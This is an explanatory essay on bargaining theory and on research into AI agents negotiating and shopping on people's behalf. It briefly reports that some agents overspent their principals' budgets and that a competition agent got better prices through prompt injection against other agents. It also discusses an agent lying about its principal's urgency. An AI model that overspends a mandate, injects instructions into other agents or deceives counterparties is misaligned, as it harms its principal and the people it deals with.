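Adding a second item makes fully efficient trade possible only in some cases. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, Figueroa and Skreta (2026) study two items that are either complements, worth more together than separately, or substitutes, worth less together. If one person owns an electric bicycle and the other owns a battery that fits it, fully efficient trade can be possible, because each would pay extra to complete the pair. If the seller owns both, the original impossibility result applies again. With substitutes, the pattern reverses. Efficient trade is possible in some cases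 when the seller owns two similar bicycles, because the seller may be glad to get rid of one, especially if storing both is a nuisance.

### Sealed offers

Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, analysed a simple alternative to haggling, in which the buyer and seller each submit one sealed offer. If the buyer's offer is higher, they trade at the average of the two. Otherwise there is no deal. Suppose again that each value is equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $100. In one equilibrium, a buyer with value *b* and a seller with value *s* make these offers:

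buyer's offer = ⅔*b* + 8.33

seller's offer = ⅔*s* + 25

In the bicycle example, the buyer offers $61.67, the seller asks $58.33, and they trade at $60. If the bicycle were worth only $70 to the buyer, she would offer $55 and they would miss a deal worth $20. They trade only if the buyer's offer is at least the seller's asking price, which requires *b* − *s* ≥ 25, so the gap between their values must be at least a quarter of the range.

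If *d* is the gap as a fraction of the range, its probability density is 1 − *d*, so larger gaps are rarer. The expected gain from all worthwhile deals is the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. Sealed offers complete only the deals with a gap of at least 1/4, so their expected gain is the same integral starting at 1/4. This is 9/64, which is 27/32, or about 84%, of the possible gain. The 44% of worthwhile deals that are lost are the least valuable ones. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no equilibrium of any voluntary, unsubsidised procedure yields a higher expected gain in this example.

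Honest offers would do better if both sides made them, but each side gains by misstating its value. If sellers always asked for exactly their value, a buyer with a value of $80 would do best to offer $53.33. Her expected gain would be $21.33, compared with $16 if she offered $80.

The 84% is not guaranteed, because the game has other, less efficient equilibria. *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* describes eight experiments in which people still captured a large portion of the gains, and their behaviour resembled the equilibrium with straight-line formulas like those above.

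Many possible deals also fail in ordinary haggling. Freyberger and Larsen (2024), in *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, analysed 12,012 eBay negotiations over 36 products from 2012 and 2013. They couldn't observe how much buyers and sellers valued the items, so they calculated limits from the offers each side made and refused. For the median product, at least 37% of negotiations failed even though the buyer valued the item more than the seller did. For one popular mobile phone, the figure was at least 46%. Better haggling might have saved some of these deals, but the 44% in the uniform example shows that a high failure rate can occur even under the best possible procedure.

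### What a marketplace could offer instead of haggling

A marketplace can choose which procedure its agents use. The table compares several of them when both values are equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $100.

| Procedure | Chance of a deal | Total expected gain | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile deal (unattainable) | 50% | $16.67 | 100% |
| Sealed offers | 28% | $14.06 | 84% |
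| Posted price of $50 | 25% | $12.50 | 75% |
| Seller's ultimatum | 25% | $12.50 | 75% |
| Mediator that maximises its own profit | 12.5% | $8.33 | 50% |

With a **posted price**, the marketplace sets a price and each side accepts or refuses it. Each learns only the other's yes or no. Neither has a reason to lie, as long as their answers don't affect later prices. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, proved that when the buyer's median value exceeds the seller's, any fixed price between the two medians realises at least half of the possible gains. He also points out that the best strategy is obvious, which leaves little room for mistakes. An AI agent has no conversation in which it could reveal its price limit or be swayed by an appeal to sympathy.

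The drawback of a fixed price is that it prevents some deals that would benefit both sides, because it is too high for the buyer or too low for the seller. A bicycle worth $45 to the buyer and $20 to the seller won't sell at $50. If the marketplace profits from its data, it may also stop offering everyone the same price. For example, it could show a price of $79 to a buyer who has been looking at $80 bicycles. She would then have a reason to hide her browsing, or to have her agent browse without logging in.

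Sealed offers let more deals go through, but the marketplace sees both offers, and the traders can also learn a lot about each other. In the bicycle example, the seller asked $58.33 and received $60, so he can work out that the buyer offered $61.67 and, if she followed the equilibrium, that her value is $80. This no longer matters for the bicycle sale, but it could matter if they trade again.

If the marketplace sold the buyer's offer to the seller in advance, the seller could match it. The buyer's offer would then set the price, so her best offer would fall to $40. This seller needs at least $50, so the leak would prevent the deal. A rule against showing one side's offer to the other therefore protects sellers as well as buyers.

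An **auction** uses competition among buyers to set the price. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Understating her value can't lower the price a buyer pays, but it can lose her a bicycle she wanted, so her agent can bid her true value. The marketplace learns every bid, but it can keep the bids secret and tell the seller only the price.

The seller still has a reason to overstate his limit. If his value is $20, his best minimum price is $60, the same as the ultimatum in the earlier example. That minimum blocks a worthwhile deal 40% of the time with one buyer, but only about 8% of the time with five. Gresik and Satterthwaite, in *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency*, prove more generally that the loss from private information shrinks as more traders join a well-designed market. Bringing traders together is harder for one-of-a-kind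 goods, although an agent can widen the market by treating similar bicycles as alternatives.

A marketplace that earns a commission and can see the bids could insert a fake one to raise the price. If the two highest bids are $80 and $65, a fake bid of $79 raises the winner's price from $65 to $79. Once agents suspect this, they will stop bidding honestly.

Auctions can also cover several terms. Tradesmen could each propose a time and a price, and the customer's agent would choose the best combination without stating her priorities. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026) simulated a similar market, where an AI merchant and three simple bots competed for 24 customers. After each auction, every merchant saw the winning product and its price, but not the losing bids or how much the customer valued anything, so they could learn about customers only gradually, from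 their choices. Even the best of the 11 models tested earned less than a third of the profit it could have made by knowing each customer's preferences and charging the most profitable price.

A **trusted mediator** asks both sides for their reservation prices and decides whether they trade. If it always set the price at the midpoint, this would be equivalent to the sealed-offer game, and both sides would have the same reason to misstate. It can make honest reporting the best strategy by setting the price at (*b* + *s* + 50)/3 and allowing a deal only when *b* exceeds *s* by at least $25. A buyer with a value of $80 who reports $70 pays $3.33 less in each deal she makes, but she loses the deals with sellers whose values are between $45 and $55, so her expected gain falls from $15.13 to $14.63.

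This mediator must reject some deals that the reported limits show to be worthwhile. If the buyer reports a limit of $80 and the seller reports $60, it must announce that there is no deal, without giving the reason. If it arranged the sale, agents would learn that they could understate how far they would go without losing anything.

eBay already has a feature somewhat like this. A seller can secretly set one price above which eBay accepts offers automatically and another below which it refuses them. Freyberger and Larsen found a lower minimum rate of missed deals when sellers used this feature. But the sellers chose to use it, so they may have differed from the others in the first place.

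A mediator that seeks its own profit can leave both buyer and seller worse off. Myerson and Satterthwaite calculated what a profit-maximizing broker would do if it controlled the only trading channel. In the uniform example, it would allow a deal only when the gap was at least $50, so the bicycle wouldn't sell. It would keep the difference between what the buyer paid and what the seller received, earning $4.17 per meeting on average. The buyer and seller would gain $2.08 each, compared with $7.03 each from sealed offers. A rival marketplace would limit this power only if people could take their agents there.

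### Whether cheaper bargaining changes the market

A posted price saves time, which is one reason shops use it. In the uniform example, sealed offers produce an extra $1.56 per meeting, or 78 cents for each side. That gain isn't worth the trouble if sealed offers take each person ten minutes, but it is if an agent can do the work for a few cents.

*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument for the whole economy. The title refers to Ronald Coase, an economist who argued in 1937 that the costs of using markets shape how people organise business. These transaction costs include learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side complies. Much of this is human labour that agents could do very cheaply. In the paper's example, an agent could start negotiating a summer 2027 rental in January 2026 and pursue many owners at once.

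They think the greatest change could come from procedures that used to be too much work for people. For example, the deferred acceptance algorithm, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, matches two groups according to their rankings of each other. Customers could rank tradesmen and appointment times, and tradesmen could rank customers. No customer and tradesman would then both prefer each other to their assigned matches. The side that makes the proposals can safely give its true rankings. Few people would rank hundreds of options, but an agent could do it from a short description of what its principal wants. It would have to know its principal well, however, and the agents in Project Swap often misjudged which books their principals preferred.

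Agents could also make it safer to ask questions. A job applicant may avoid asking about maternity leave because the question suggests something about her plans. Shahidi and colleagues propose that both sides commit their agents in advance to asking every legally permitted question and passing on only the relevant answers. The same idea would help a bicycle buyer who needs delivery by Saturday. If every buyer's agent asked about every delivery day, asking about Saturday would no longer reveal her deadline.

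However, non-binding messages don't remove an agent's incentive to hide its limit, so the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem still applies. Agents may also use the extra rounds badly. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* tested nine models in 9,840 negotiations where the buyer had private information about demand. The models reached agreement in 98.9% of them, but took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark. Under the study's assumptions about how quickly gains shrink with delay, this lost 21–34% of the possible gains.

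Agents can also flood a market with offers because sending them takes little effort. If a buyer's agent contacts 40 sellers, each seller's agent has to respond without knowing whether the buyer is serious. Shahidi and colleagues point to employers who struggle to pick the right candidate from masses of AI-written job applications. They expect platforms to bring back some costs, such as a fee for each post. A small deposit with each bicycle offer would serve the same purpose, although it would give up part of the saving.

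Lower search costs also do not guarantee lower prices. Price differences between sellers largely persisted online, although many economists had expected the internet to eliminate them. Shahidi and colleagues warn that firms may make prices harder to compare, or use what agents reveal to charge each customer more. Buyers' agents may respond by withholding information, which would also make it harder to find good trades across several terms. An agent that favours the first offer it receives will lose much of the benefit of searching widely.

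Shahidi and colleagues distinguish an agent that the user brings to a marketplace from a "bowling-shoe" agent that the marketplace lends out. The borrowed agent is convenient and may have better data, but it can steer its user towards products that benefit the platform. MIT IDE's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* notes that a user can't see whether an agent has a reason to promote sponsored products or will keep her information private. If the marketplace has a stake in the price, its agent is in much the same position as the profit-seeking broker once it knows her $80 limit.

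Rothschild, in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, expects agents that consumers control to win out, but warns that platforms could prevent this by restricting which agents can communicate with each other. Those restrictions would keep transaction costs high even if the technology were almost free. Rothschild also argues that agents should be judged against the person they replace, not against a nearly all-knowing ideal. By that standard, a search agent only has to find a better bicycle than the buyer would have found in the same time. If it can also commit her money, its mistakes cost more, so she needs stronger protection than she would with an agent that only makes suggestions.

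## Simulated negotiations between two agents

Before language models could haggle, programmers had to write an agent's bargaining style as a formula. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998), in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, set out several kinds of concession rule. In the simplest, the agent's offer depends only on how much time has passed. If a buyer's agent opens at *p*₀, has a reservation price of *r* and must finish by time *T*, its offer at time *t* is

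*p*(*t*) = *p*₀ + (*r* − *p*₀)(*t*/*T*)^(1/*b*)

The number *b* controls how early the agent concedes. Suppose a buyer's agent opens at $40 for the bicycle and has a limit of $80. Halfway to the deadline, *t*/*T* is 0.5. A tough agent with *b* = 0.5 squares this to get 0.25, so it has moved a quarter of the way from its opening offer to its limit and offers $50. A soft agent with *b* = 2 takes the square root, about 0.71, and offers about $68. Both offer $80 at the deadline.

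How much an agent gains by being tough depends on the other agent. Suppose the seller's agent opens at $90 and follows the same kind of rule down to its limit of $50, and the two agree as soon as their offers meet. They have 30 rounds, and in each round there is a 1% chance that the talks collapse for an outside reason, such as the seller finding another customer.

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Round of agreement | Price | Buyer's expected gain | Seller's expected gain |
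|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | Soft | 12 | $65.00 | $13.30 | $13.30 |
| Tough | Soft | 20 | $57.48 | $18.42 | $6.12 |
| Soft | Tough | 20 | $72.52 | $6.12 | $18.42 |
| Tough | Tough | 24 | $65.00 | $11.79 | $11.79 |

The buyer and the seller each do better with a tough agent, whichever kind the other side uses. But if both choose tough agents, they reach the same $65 price as with two soft agents, take twice as many rounds to get there, and each expect to gain $1.51 less. As with ultimatums, a developer that serves both sides has a reason to make its agents softer than any single user would choose.

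A rule that only follows the clock is also easy to exploit. A seller's agent that recognises it can stop conceding and wait for the $80. Faratin and colleagues also described rules that imitate the counterparty's concessions, so that a stubborn seller's agent gains nothing by waiting. (Two stubborn imitators can get stuck, of course.)

Researchers have pitted such agents against each other every year since 2010 in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition. The competition is still growing, with 173 new teams this year and one of its rankings based on 25,600 negotiations (ANAC, 2026). Agents that concede little until late, such as the 2011 winner, HardHeaded, have often done well.

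When concessions come late, an agent needs a good rule for accepting offers. A common rule is to accept any offer at least as good as the one the agent is about to make. Under this rule, a very tough buyer's agent with *b* = 0.1, about to offer $68.50 in round 29 of 30, would refuse $72 and probably lose the bicycle. Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker (2013), in *Acceptance Conditions in Automated Negotiation*, found that other rules performed better. Near the deadline, an agent does better to compare the offer with what it can still expect to get. An agent can therefore bargain hard and still accept readily at the end, so its mandate should cover bargaining and acceptance separately.

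### Strong models against weak ones

Zhu and colleagues tested how language models bargain when given only light guidance rather than a concession formula. They used 100 real products, including electronics, cars and houses. Wholesale costs are rarely public, so they had OpenAI's GPT-4o estimate them. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer's agent knew the budget.

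Nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba bargained over 50 of the products, in every pairing of buyer and seller. Each pairing negotiated over each product with five different buyer budgets, for a total of 20,250 negotiations. For a phone that costs the shop $700 and retails at $1,000, the budgets would be $1,200, $1,000, $850, $700 and $560. At $560, the right outcome is no deal.

OpenAI's o3 did best overall, getting the largest discounts as a buyer and giving very small ones as a seller, and the much older GPT-3.5 did worst. The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, the best and worst buyers' agents got discounts only 2.6 percentage points apart, but with GPT-3.5 as the buyer, the discount varied by up to 14.9 points depending on the seller's agent. This may be because a seller's agent can simply refuse to lower the retail price, while a buyer's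 agent has to argue it down.

Zhu and colleagues measured what a weak agent costs its principal by comparing seven pairings of agents on 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal. DeepSeek-R1 played the strong agent. When it bargained with itself, the average discount was 6.11%. When GPT-3.5 bargained with DeepSeek-R1, it got an average discount of 2.99% as the buyer and gave one of 17.35% as the seller. On a $1,000 phone, those discounts come to about $61, $30 and $174.

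They also calculated that weak buyer agents paid 1–2% more in dollars. But the average payment was about $1.4 million, so that figure mostly reflects houses. The percentage discounts are a better guide for someone buying a phone.

An agent that gets a better price on each sale can still earn less overall. GPT-4o-mini made the highest profit per sale but closed too few sales. GPT-3.5 made frequent sales, but at thin margins. GPT-4.1 avoided both problems, and its total profit was 13.3 times that of GPT-3.5.

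All nine models are now old, and newer agents bargain far better. *Piearena language agents negotiating against Yale MBAs* reports agents that outperform trained business students. A consumer's agent will presumably improve too, but the price she pays depends on how her agent compares with the seller's. Zhu and colleagues worry about shoppers who run small models on their own devices while retailers run large ones in the cloud.

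### Which failures a hard limit would prevent

The same negotiations produced four kinds of failure.

| Failure | How common it was | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Spending over budget | 0.36–11.76%, depending on the buyer's model | A price check in ordinary code |
| Paying more than the retail price | Four of the nine models did it, mostly with large budgets | The same check, with the limit at or below the retail price |
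| Endless talks | Most common with weak models and small budgets | A cap on rounds or a better walk-away rule |
| Settling too early | Average discounts fell by nearly nine points between the budgets with the best and worst results | A target price as well as a limit |

Models that bargained well did not necessarily keep to their budgets. GPT-4o-mini exceeded its budget least often, at a rate of 0.36%, compared with 2.73% for o3 and a high of 11.76% for Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B. No model overspent when its budget was at least the retail price, so this failure would affect the people with the least to spend. A budget check outside the model would have blocked all of these purchases. Sellers' agents need a similar check on their minimum price, because they sold below cost at rates of 0.31–7.91%.

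Overpaying is harder to block. It often began when the seller's agent asked for the budget early on. The buyer's agent revealed it, and the seller's agent then quoted a price close to it and above retail. If the only limit is a $1,200 budget, an agent can still pay $1,150 for a $1,000 phone. The limit should instead be the buyer's reservation price, which can't sensibly exceed what another shop charges. An agent's setup interview should ask for both the budget and the reservation price.

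A price limit does not stop endless talks, since nobody has agreed to buy anything. Some buyers' agents kept asking for less after the seller's agent had named its lowest price. The cap of 30 rounds ended these talks, but an agent could have left much earlier, for instance once the seller's agent had repeated a price above the buyer's limit three times.

A limit also wouldn't stop an agent from settling too early. Agents with a generous budget tended to accept as soon as the price fell below it. Some of the nine-point difference may be arithmetic, because a buyer with $700 can't get a $1,000 phone without a 30% discount. Still, the result is another reason to give an agent a target, such as $60 for the bicycle, as well as its $80 limit.

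A developer could go further and leave the $80 limit out of the prompt, giving the model only the target and using separate code to refuse any price above the limit. The model could then not reveal the limit, but it might give up on a deal at $75 that the buyer would have wanted. Zhu and colleagues did not test this arrangement.

One of them, Jiaxin Pei, drew a more cautious conclusion for shoppers, telling Stanford HAI that for now people might "just use it as an information search tool." That would avoid all four failures, but shoppers would give up any savings from haggling.

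### Warm and dominant prompts

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. The agents, which all ran on GPT-4o-mini but with different instructions, held 180,098 negotiations. The organisers' system prompt told the model to act as though it had never learned anything about negotiation and to take all its behaviour from the advice it received. The role and the facts of the case came next, followed by the participant's text.

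Participants practised on the sale of a used lamp, and a preliminary round covered a used table. The 197 agents in the final negotiated the price of a used chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. Each agent met every other agent in both roles, so its prompt had to work for both sides, such as buyer and seller or landlord and tenant. In the furniture sales, the agents knew their outside option, such as a used-furniture shop's price. Agents reached a deal in 75% of the table negotiations, 68% for the chair, 63% for the rental and 69% for the job.

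GPT-4.5 scored each prompt from 0 to 100 on *warmth* (friendliness and empathy) and *dominance* (firmness and pushing one's own interests). A prompt could score high on both. One researcher rated a fifth of the prompts by hand and largely agreed with the scores.

Warm agents reached more deals in all four scenarios, but they didn't get better terms. In the rental talks, the study's regressions predict that an agent with a warmth score of 80 earns about 270 points more per negotiation than one with a score of 20. Among completed deals, however, the warmer agent earns about 107 points less, so its overall advantage comes from reaching agreement more often.

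The value of a warm agent depends on the outside option. An agent that failed to reach a rental deal got 500 points, while a typical deal gave it more than 2,700. At average dominance, the regressions imply that the warmer agent reaches a deal in about 68% of negotiations and the colder one in about 53%. If those rates and the deal terms stayed the same, the two agents would do equally well if failure were worth about 2,300 points. A buyer with a good alternative elsewhere therefore has less to gain from a warm agent than the competition's results suggest.

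Dominance had less consistent effects. In the chair sales, 60 extra points of dominance were associated with about $4.80 more per completed deal, but in the table sales they made no measurable difference. Vaccaro and colleagues also attribute more failed negotiations to dominant agents. Dominant agents' negotiations did last longer, and longer negotiations failed more often, but none of the four scenarios shows a statistically significant direct link between dominance and reaching a deal.

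Warmth also increased the total value created in the rental and employment talks, again because more of them ended in agreement. Among talks that reached a deal, warmth made no clear difference to the deal's total value, and dominance reduced it very slightly. In the rental talks, a dominance score 60 points higher reduced the deal's total value by about 20 points out of 5,500.

These are correlations, because people chose their own prompts, and those who wrote warm prompts may also have written better ones in other ways. The two traits together explain about 1% or less of the variation in money or points between negotiations. Participants who entered both rounds seem to have drawn the opposite lesson, since they made their agents colder and more dominant after seeing the preliminary results.

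Averages hide differences between individual agents. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", whose prompt demanded ruthless tactics. Other agents kept walking away from it, so it struggled to gain much for itself. Another agent, "Therapist 2.0", was told to build rapport above all, and then to use what it learned to get "every drop of value" from the deal. It did well on nearly everything, though a consumer might hesitate to negotiate against it.

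The prompt for NegoMate, the overall winner, told it to work out its goals, the importance of each term and its walk-away point before writing to the counterparty, and to keep this reasoning private. Another agent got some of the best prices through prompt injection, but its counterparties rated it among the least pleasant to deal with. NegoMate's approach is the easiest for an ordinary user to copy, and a developer can build the same preparation into every agent.

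### Language models and Rubinstein's formula

Rubinstein's model predicts the exact price that two bargainers will agree on if they know each other's limits and patience, which is more specific than predicting that "warm agents close more deals". Deng and colleagues compared this prediction with the behaviour of Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

The first simulations used agents that knew only their own limits, each set at one of ten figures from $1,000 to $1,900. When a deal would benefit both sides, the agents reached one about 92% of the time. On average, the price differed from the midpoint of the bargaining range by no more than about 9% of the range's width. The agents also made about 5% of the deals they should have refused.

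The 92% looks higher than theory allows for rational bargainers with private limits, but the agents may have reached it by conceding too much. In one sample conversation, the buyer's agent accepted $1,100, its limit, and left the whole $100 gain to the seller. An agent that always concedes as far as it can without losing its principal money will complete nearly every worthwhile deal, but a shrewder counterparty could take nearly all the gain.

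For the comparison with Rubinstein's formula, each agent knew the other's limit, and the seller's agent always opened. The formula predicts that the seller's share of the gain doesn't depend on the size of the gain. The seller's limit was $1,000, and the share leveled off once the buyer's limit reached about $2,000. It averaged 78% when both agents were told to close quickly because they were busy, and 63% when both were told to be patient.

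If both sides have the same discount factor *d*, the formula gives the first mover a share of 1/(1 + *d*). Solving for *d* gives 0.28 for the busy agents and 0.59 for the patient ones. In the bicycle example, the seller's agent would get $73.40 from a busy counterparty and $68.90 from a patient one.

A discount factor of 0.28 means preferring $29 now to $100 one message later. No buyer who says she is busy means she is that impatient. Deng and colleagues inferred these factors from the prices, so the factors fit the formula by construction. The real evidence for the formula is the steady share, which appeared only when the gains were large.

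In another variation, the seller's agent no longer knew the buyer's limit, but the buyer's agent still knew the seller's. The busy agents then settled near the midpoint, which for the bicycle is $65 instead of $73.40. The buyer would save $8.40 by keeping her limit private, more than the $4.50 saved by making both agents patient.

In these tests, either both agents were busy or neither was. The formula predicts a price of $75.87 if only the buyer's agent is busy, but testing that prediction would require an experiment in which the two agents differ in patience.

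### Private information in a supply chain

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* includes such an experiment, with newer models and a harder problem. A seller makes goods for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells them for $60. Only the buyer knows whether average demand is 80 units or 40. They bargain over the quantity and the total payment, and neither side earns anything if they don't agree within ten rounds.

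The best order is 80 units if demand is strong and 40 if it is weak, which gives the two firms about $2,161 or $961 of expected profit to share, respectively. A buyer who expects strong demand may therefore pretend to expect weak demand to get a lower price. In the theoretical solution, a seller who moves first offers a contract that only a buyer expecting strong demand would accept. If the buyer refuses, the seller learns that demand is weak, and the two agree on the buyer's counteroffer in the second round.

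The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, with three levels of capability from each. They took more rounds than the theory predicts but captured 95.4% of the possible profit before any deduction for delay. The strongest group captured 98.9% and the weakest 91.0%. Losses are much larger after that deduction, but this matters little to most consumers because a round between two models takes seconds.

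Bad contracts are a more serious problem. The weakest models accepted a deal that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. Such a loss can be hard to see. For example, a buyer who pays $3,200 for 80 units loses $800 if weak demand means she can sell only about 40 of them at $60 each, even though she paid just $40 a unit.

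A price cap would not prevent this mistake, because the unit price is reasonable. The check has to calculate what the whole contract is worth to the principal. A consumer faces the same problem with a phone contract or a bulk discount. Her agent's developer could write code that adds up every payment over the full term before the agent can accept.

The split of profit also depended on which company made the model. When two copies of a model bargained, the buyer's side took 70% of the profit on average with Alibaba's Qwen models, 50% with Google's Gemini and 40% with OpenAI's. Bargaining between copies can't show whether Qwen buys well or sells badly, but matches between the companies' strongest models help. In those matches, Qwen kept only 27% as a seller, while Gemini took 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller. A capable model can evidently be a poor choice for one side of a sale. These results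 may change with the next release, so a developer should test its agents in both roles each time it updates the model.

Patience, specified through discount factors in the prompts, accounted for 90% of the variation in the division of profit that the experiment's design could explain. A principal can set an agent's patience, unlike the models' other habits. Even a firm in a hurry can tell its agent to bargain patiently, because a few more rounds won't noticeably delay the firm.

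It is less clear whether a consumer would benefit as much. Both agents in the study received both discount factors as facts, so the effect could come from the patient agent's own firmness or from the other agent's belief that the patient agent can wait. A real seller's agent would have only the buyer's agent's word for that, and an agent that says "there's no rush" on behalf of someone who needs a bicycle by Saturday is lying. An instruction to concede slowly and not mention the deadline avoids the lie, but none of these experiments measured how well it works.

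Conversation also affected the results. When the agents could exchange only numbers, the buyer's share with GPT-5-mini rose from 41.9% to 51.3%, while results with the stronger Gemini models shifted towards the seller. Replacing chat with an offer form in a marketplace would therefore help some users and hurt others, depending on which models they use.

### What simulated principals leave out

These simulations involved no real buyers or sellers. The researchers gave each agent an exact limit, budget or profit formula, so the results show how well agents pursue a stated goal. They can't show whether an agent has understood its principal, which was a weakness in Project Swap. Real buyers often don't know their own limit until they see the item.

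The competition also had no people who could be pleased or annoyed with the outcome, so AI models rated how satisfied each agent's counterparty would be. Vaccaro and colleagues checked this method against people's ratings of other negotiations and found a correlation of 0.576, which is respectable but far from a substitute for asking people. After a completed deal, the average rating was close to 5.7 in every scenario, with little variation, so the ratings mostly reflected whether the agents had reached a deal. A buyer may be less satisfied if she learns that her friendly agent paid $10 more than it had to.

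Each negotiation in the competition was also separate, so an agent could bluff or pressure its counterparty without consequences in later deals. On a real marketplace, sellers could learn how each developer's agents behave. Warmth might then become more valuable, or sellers might learn to exploit it. The goods also had no hidden defects, so failing to ask about them never hurt an agent's results.

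Finally, none of these agents could ask its principal a question. A real buyer's agent could stop at $70 and check with the buyer, who might then raise her limit, call off the purchase or say she has found a bicycle elsewhere. The simulations don't measure how many bad deals checking would prevent, or how many good deals would go to other buyers while the agent waited.

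## Simulated markets with many agents

In the simulations so far, each agent negotiated with one counterparty at a time. In a market, a buyer's agent also has to find its own outside option. It chooses which sellers to contact, how many replies to wait for and when to stop looking, while other agents compete for the same goods. Even an agent that haggles well can overpay for a bicycle if it buys from the first seller to reply.

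### Searching for a seller

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which language models acted for 100 customers and 300 businesses. It had two versions, one with Mexican restaurants and one with contractors. A customer's agent might have to find crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The agent searched a directory, asked businesses about prices and amenities, received their proposals and paid for one.

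A purchase counted as a success only if it included everything the customer wanted. The researchers valued a successful meal at twice its average price. If flautas usually cost $11, a customer who paid $9 for them at a suitable restaurant gained $13. If she also wanted live music and the restaurant had none, she lost the $9. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a summary of the research, puts the best possible total for all customers at about $2,200.

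When each agent received the three best-matching businesses, several models, including GPT-4.1, came close to the best possible result. Agents generally did worse when they had to write their own searches. Even so, the leading commercial models beat a shopper who buys from the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes and ignores the amenities.

Longer lists of search results led to worse purchases. When the maximum number of results rose from three to 100, the customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (which ran with minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more than a hundred, but the customers' total gain still fell from about $1,700 to $1,350.

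Bansal and colleagues suspect that conversations with unsuitable businesses clutter the text the model works from and produce poor early proposals, which agents tend to accept. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may cope better with long lists. A developer can reduce the problem for any model by having the agent check the essentials first. For the bicycle, it could ask 20 sellers about frame size and condition, then discuss the price only with those whose answers meet the buyer's requirements.

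### Taking the first offer

Every model that bought anything strongly favoured the first proposal it received. In the results Microsoft highlights, GPT-4o chose the first of three proposals every time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 93% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 87%. The lowest rate in the study was 60%, for GPT-4.1 when choosing contractors.

These percentages are all multiples of one-fifteenth, so each is probably based on about 15 purchases. The proposals also seem to have come from identical businesses, in which case the customer lost nothing by taking the first one. Taking the first offer hurts the customer only when a later one would have been better.

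Under the search rule from bargaining theory, accepting the first offer can be the right policy if getting another quote would take a lot of time or money. But once an agent has messaged three sellers, it only has to wait a minute for the other two replies.

Suppose bicycle prices are again spread evenly between $80 and $120. A single quote averages $100. The lowest quote averages $93.33 with two quotes, $90 with three, $86.67 with five, and $83.64 with ten. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first few comparisons.

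Sellers would also adapt. If buyers' agents take the first acceptable offer, a seller gains more by replying a second sooner than by cutting the price. The fastest seller could quote just below the most that buyers will accept, and an agent that never compares offers would pay more than $100.

### Position, labels and wording

A marketplace or seller can also influence an agent before any conversation starts. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues had agents buy from mock shopping pages with eight products each. They shuffled the products' positions, varied their prices, ratings and review counts, and added labels at random. The labels therefore carried no information about quality, and any effect on sales came from the labels themselves.

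Position had a large effect on some models. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time when it appeared in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it appeared in the middle of the top row. The top left corner gave only half of that increase, so the first position isn't the best one for every agent.

The table shows how other changes affected a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

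| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" label offset a 92% price increase. If that held across so large a price change, a shop could add the label to an $80 bicycle, raise the price to about $154, and sell it just as often. A real label may reflect good reviews or few returns, but an agent that relies on it this heavily gives the marketplace a lot of power over what people buy.

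The wording of product descriptions had a less consistent effect. When an AI model rewrote one product's description without inventing features, that product's share of sales rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average, depending on the buyer's model. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no statistically significant difference, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points.

Telling the agents to ignore position did little to stop them favouring the top of the page, and they showed similar biases when given a plain text list. Also telling them to prioritise price made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" label. A user who cares mostly about price should therefore say so in the mandate, because the agent may not assume it. Besbes and colleagues report the same general pattern with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1.

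Other studies suggest that position matters less for many models. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), hotels listed fifth were on average only 3.7 percentage points less likely to be recommended than hotels listed first. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, however, being listed first raised the chance by about 26 points. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found little position bias in most language models and more in people. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found that a shopping agent chose the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when little else distinguished the products.

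The amount of reasoning a model does also matters. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and found that a product's position affected purchases mainly when the models used little reasoning. More reasoning costs the developer more, so a free agent may be easier to steer than a paid one. Sellers also benefit from more reasoning. In Ahmed and colleagues' simulated auctions, a merchant using GPT-5.4 earned $266 with reasoning off and $1,936 with reasoning set to high.

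A simple precaution is to show the model the same list several times in different orders and keep the product it chooses most often. This cancels out the effect of a product's position, but not the effect of a misleading label, which appears in every version.

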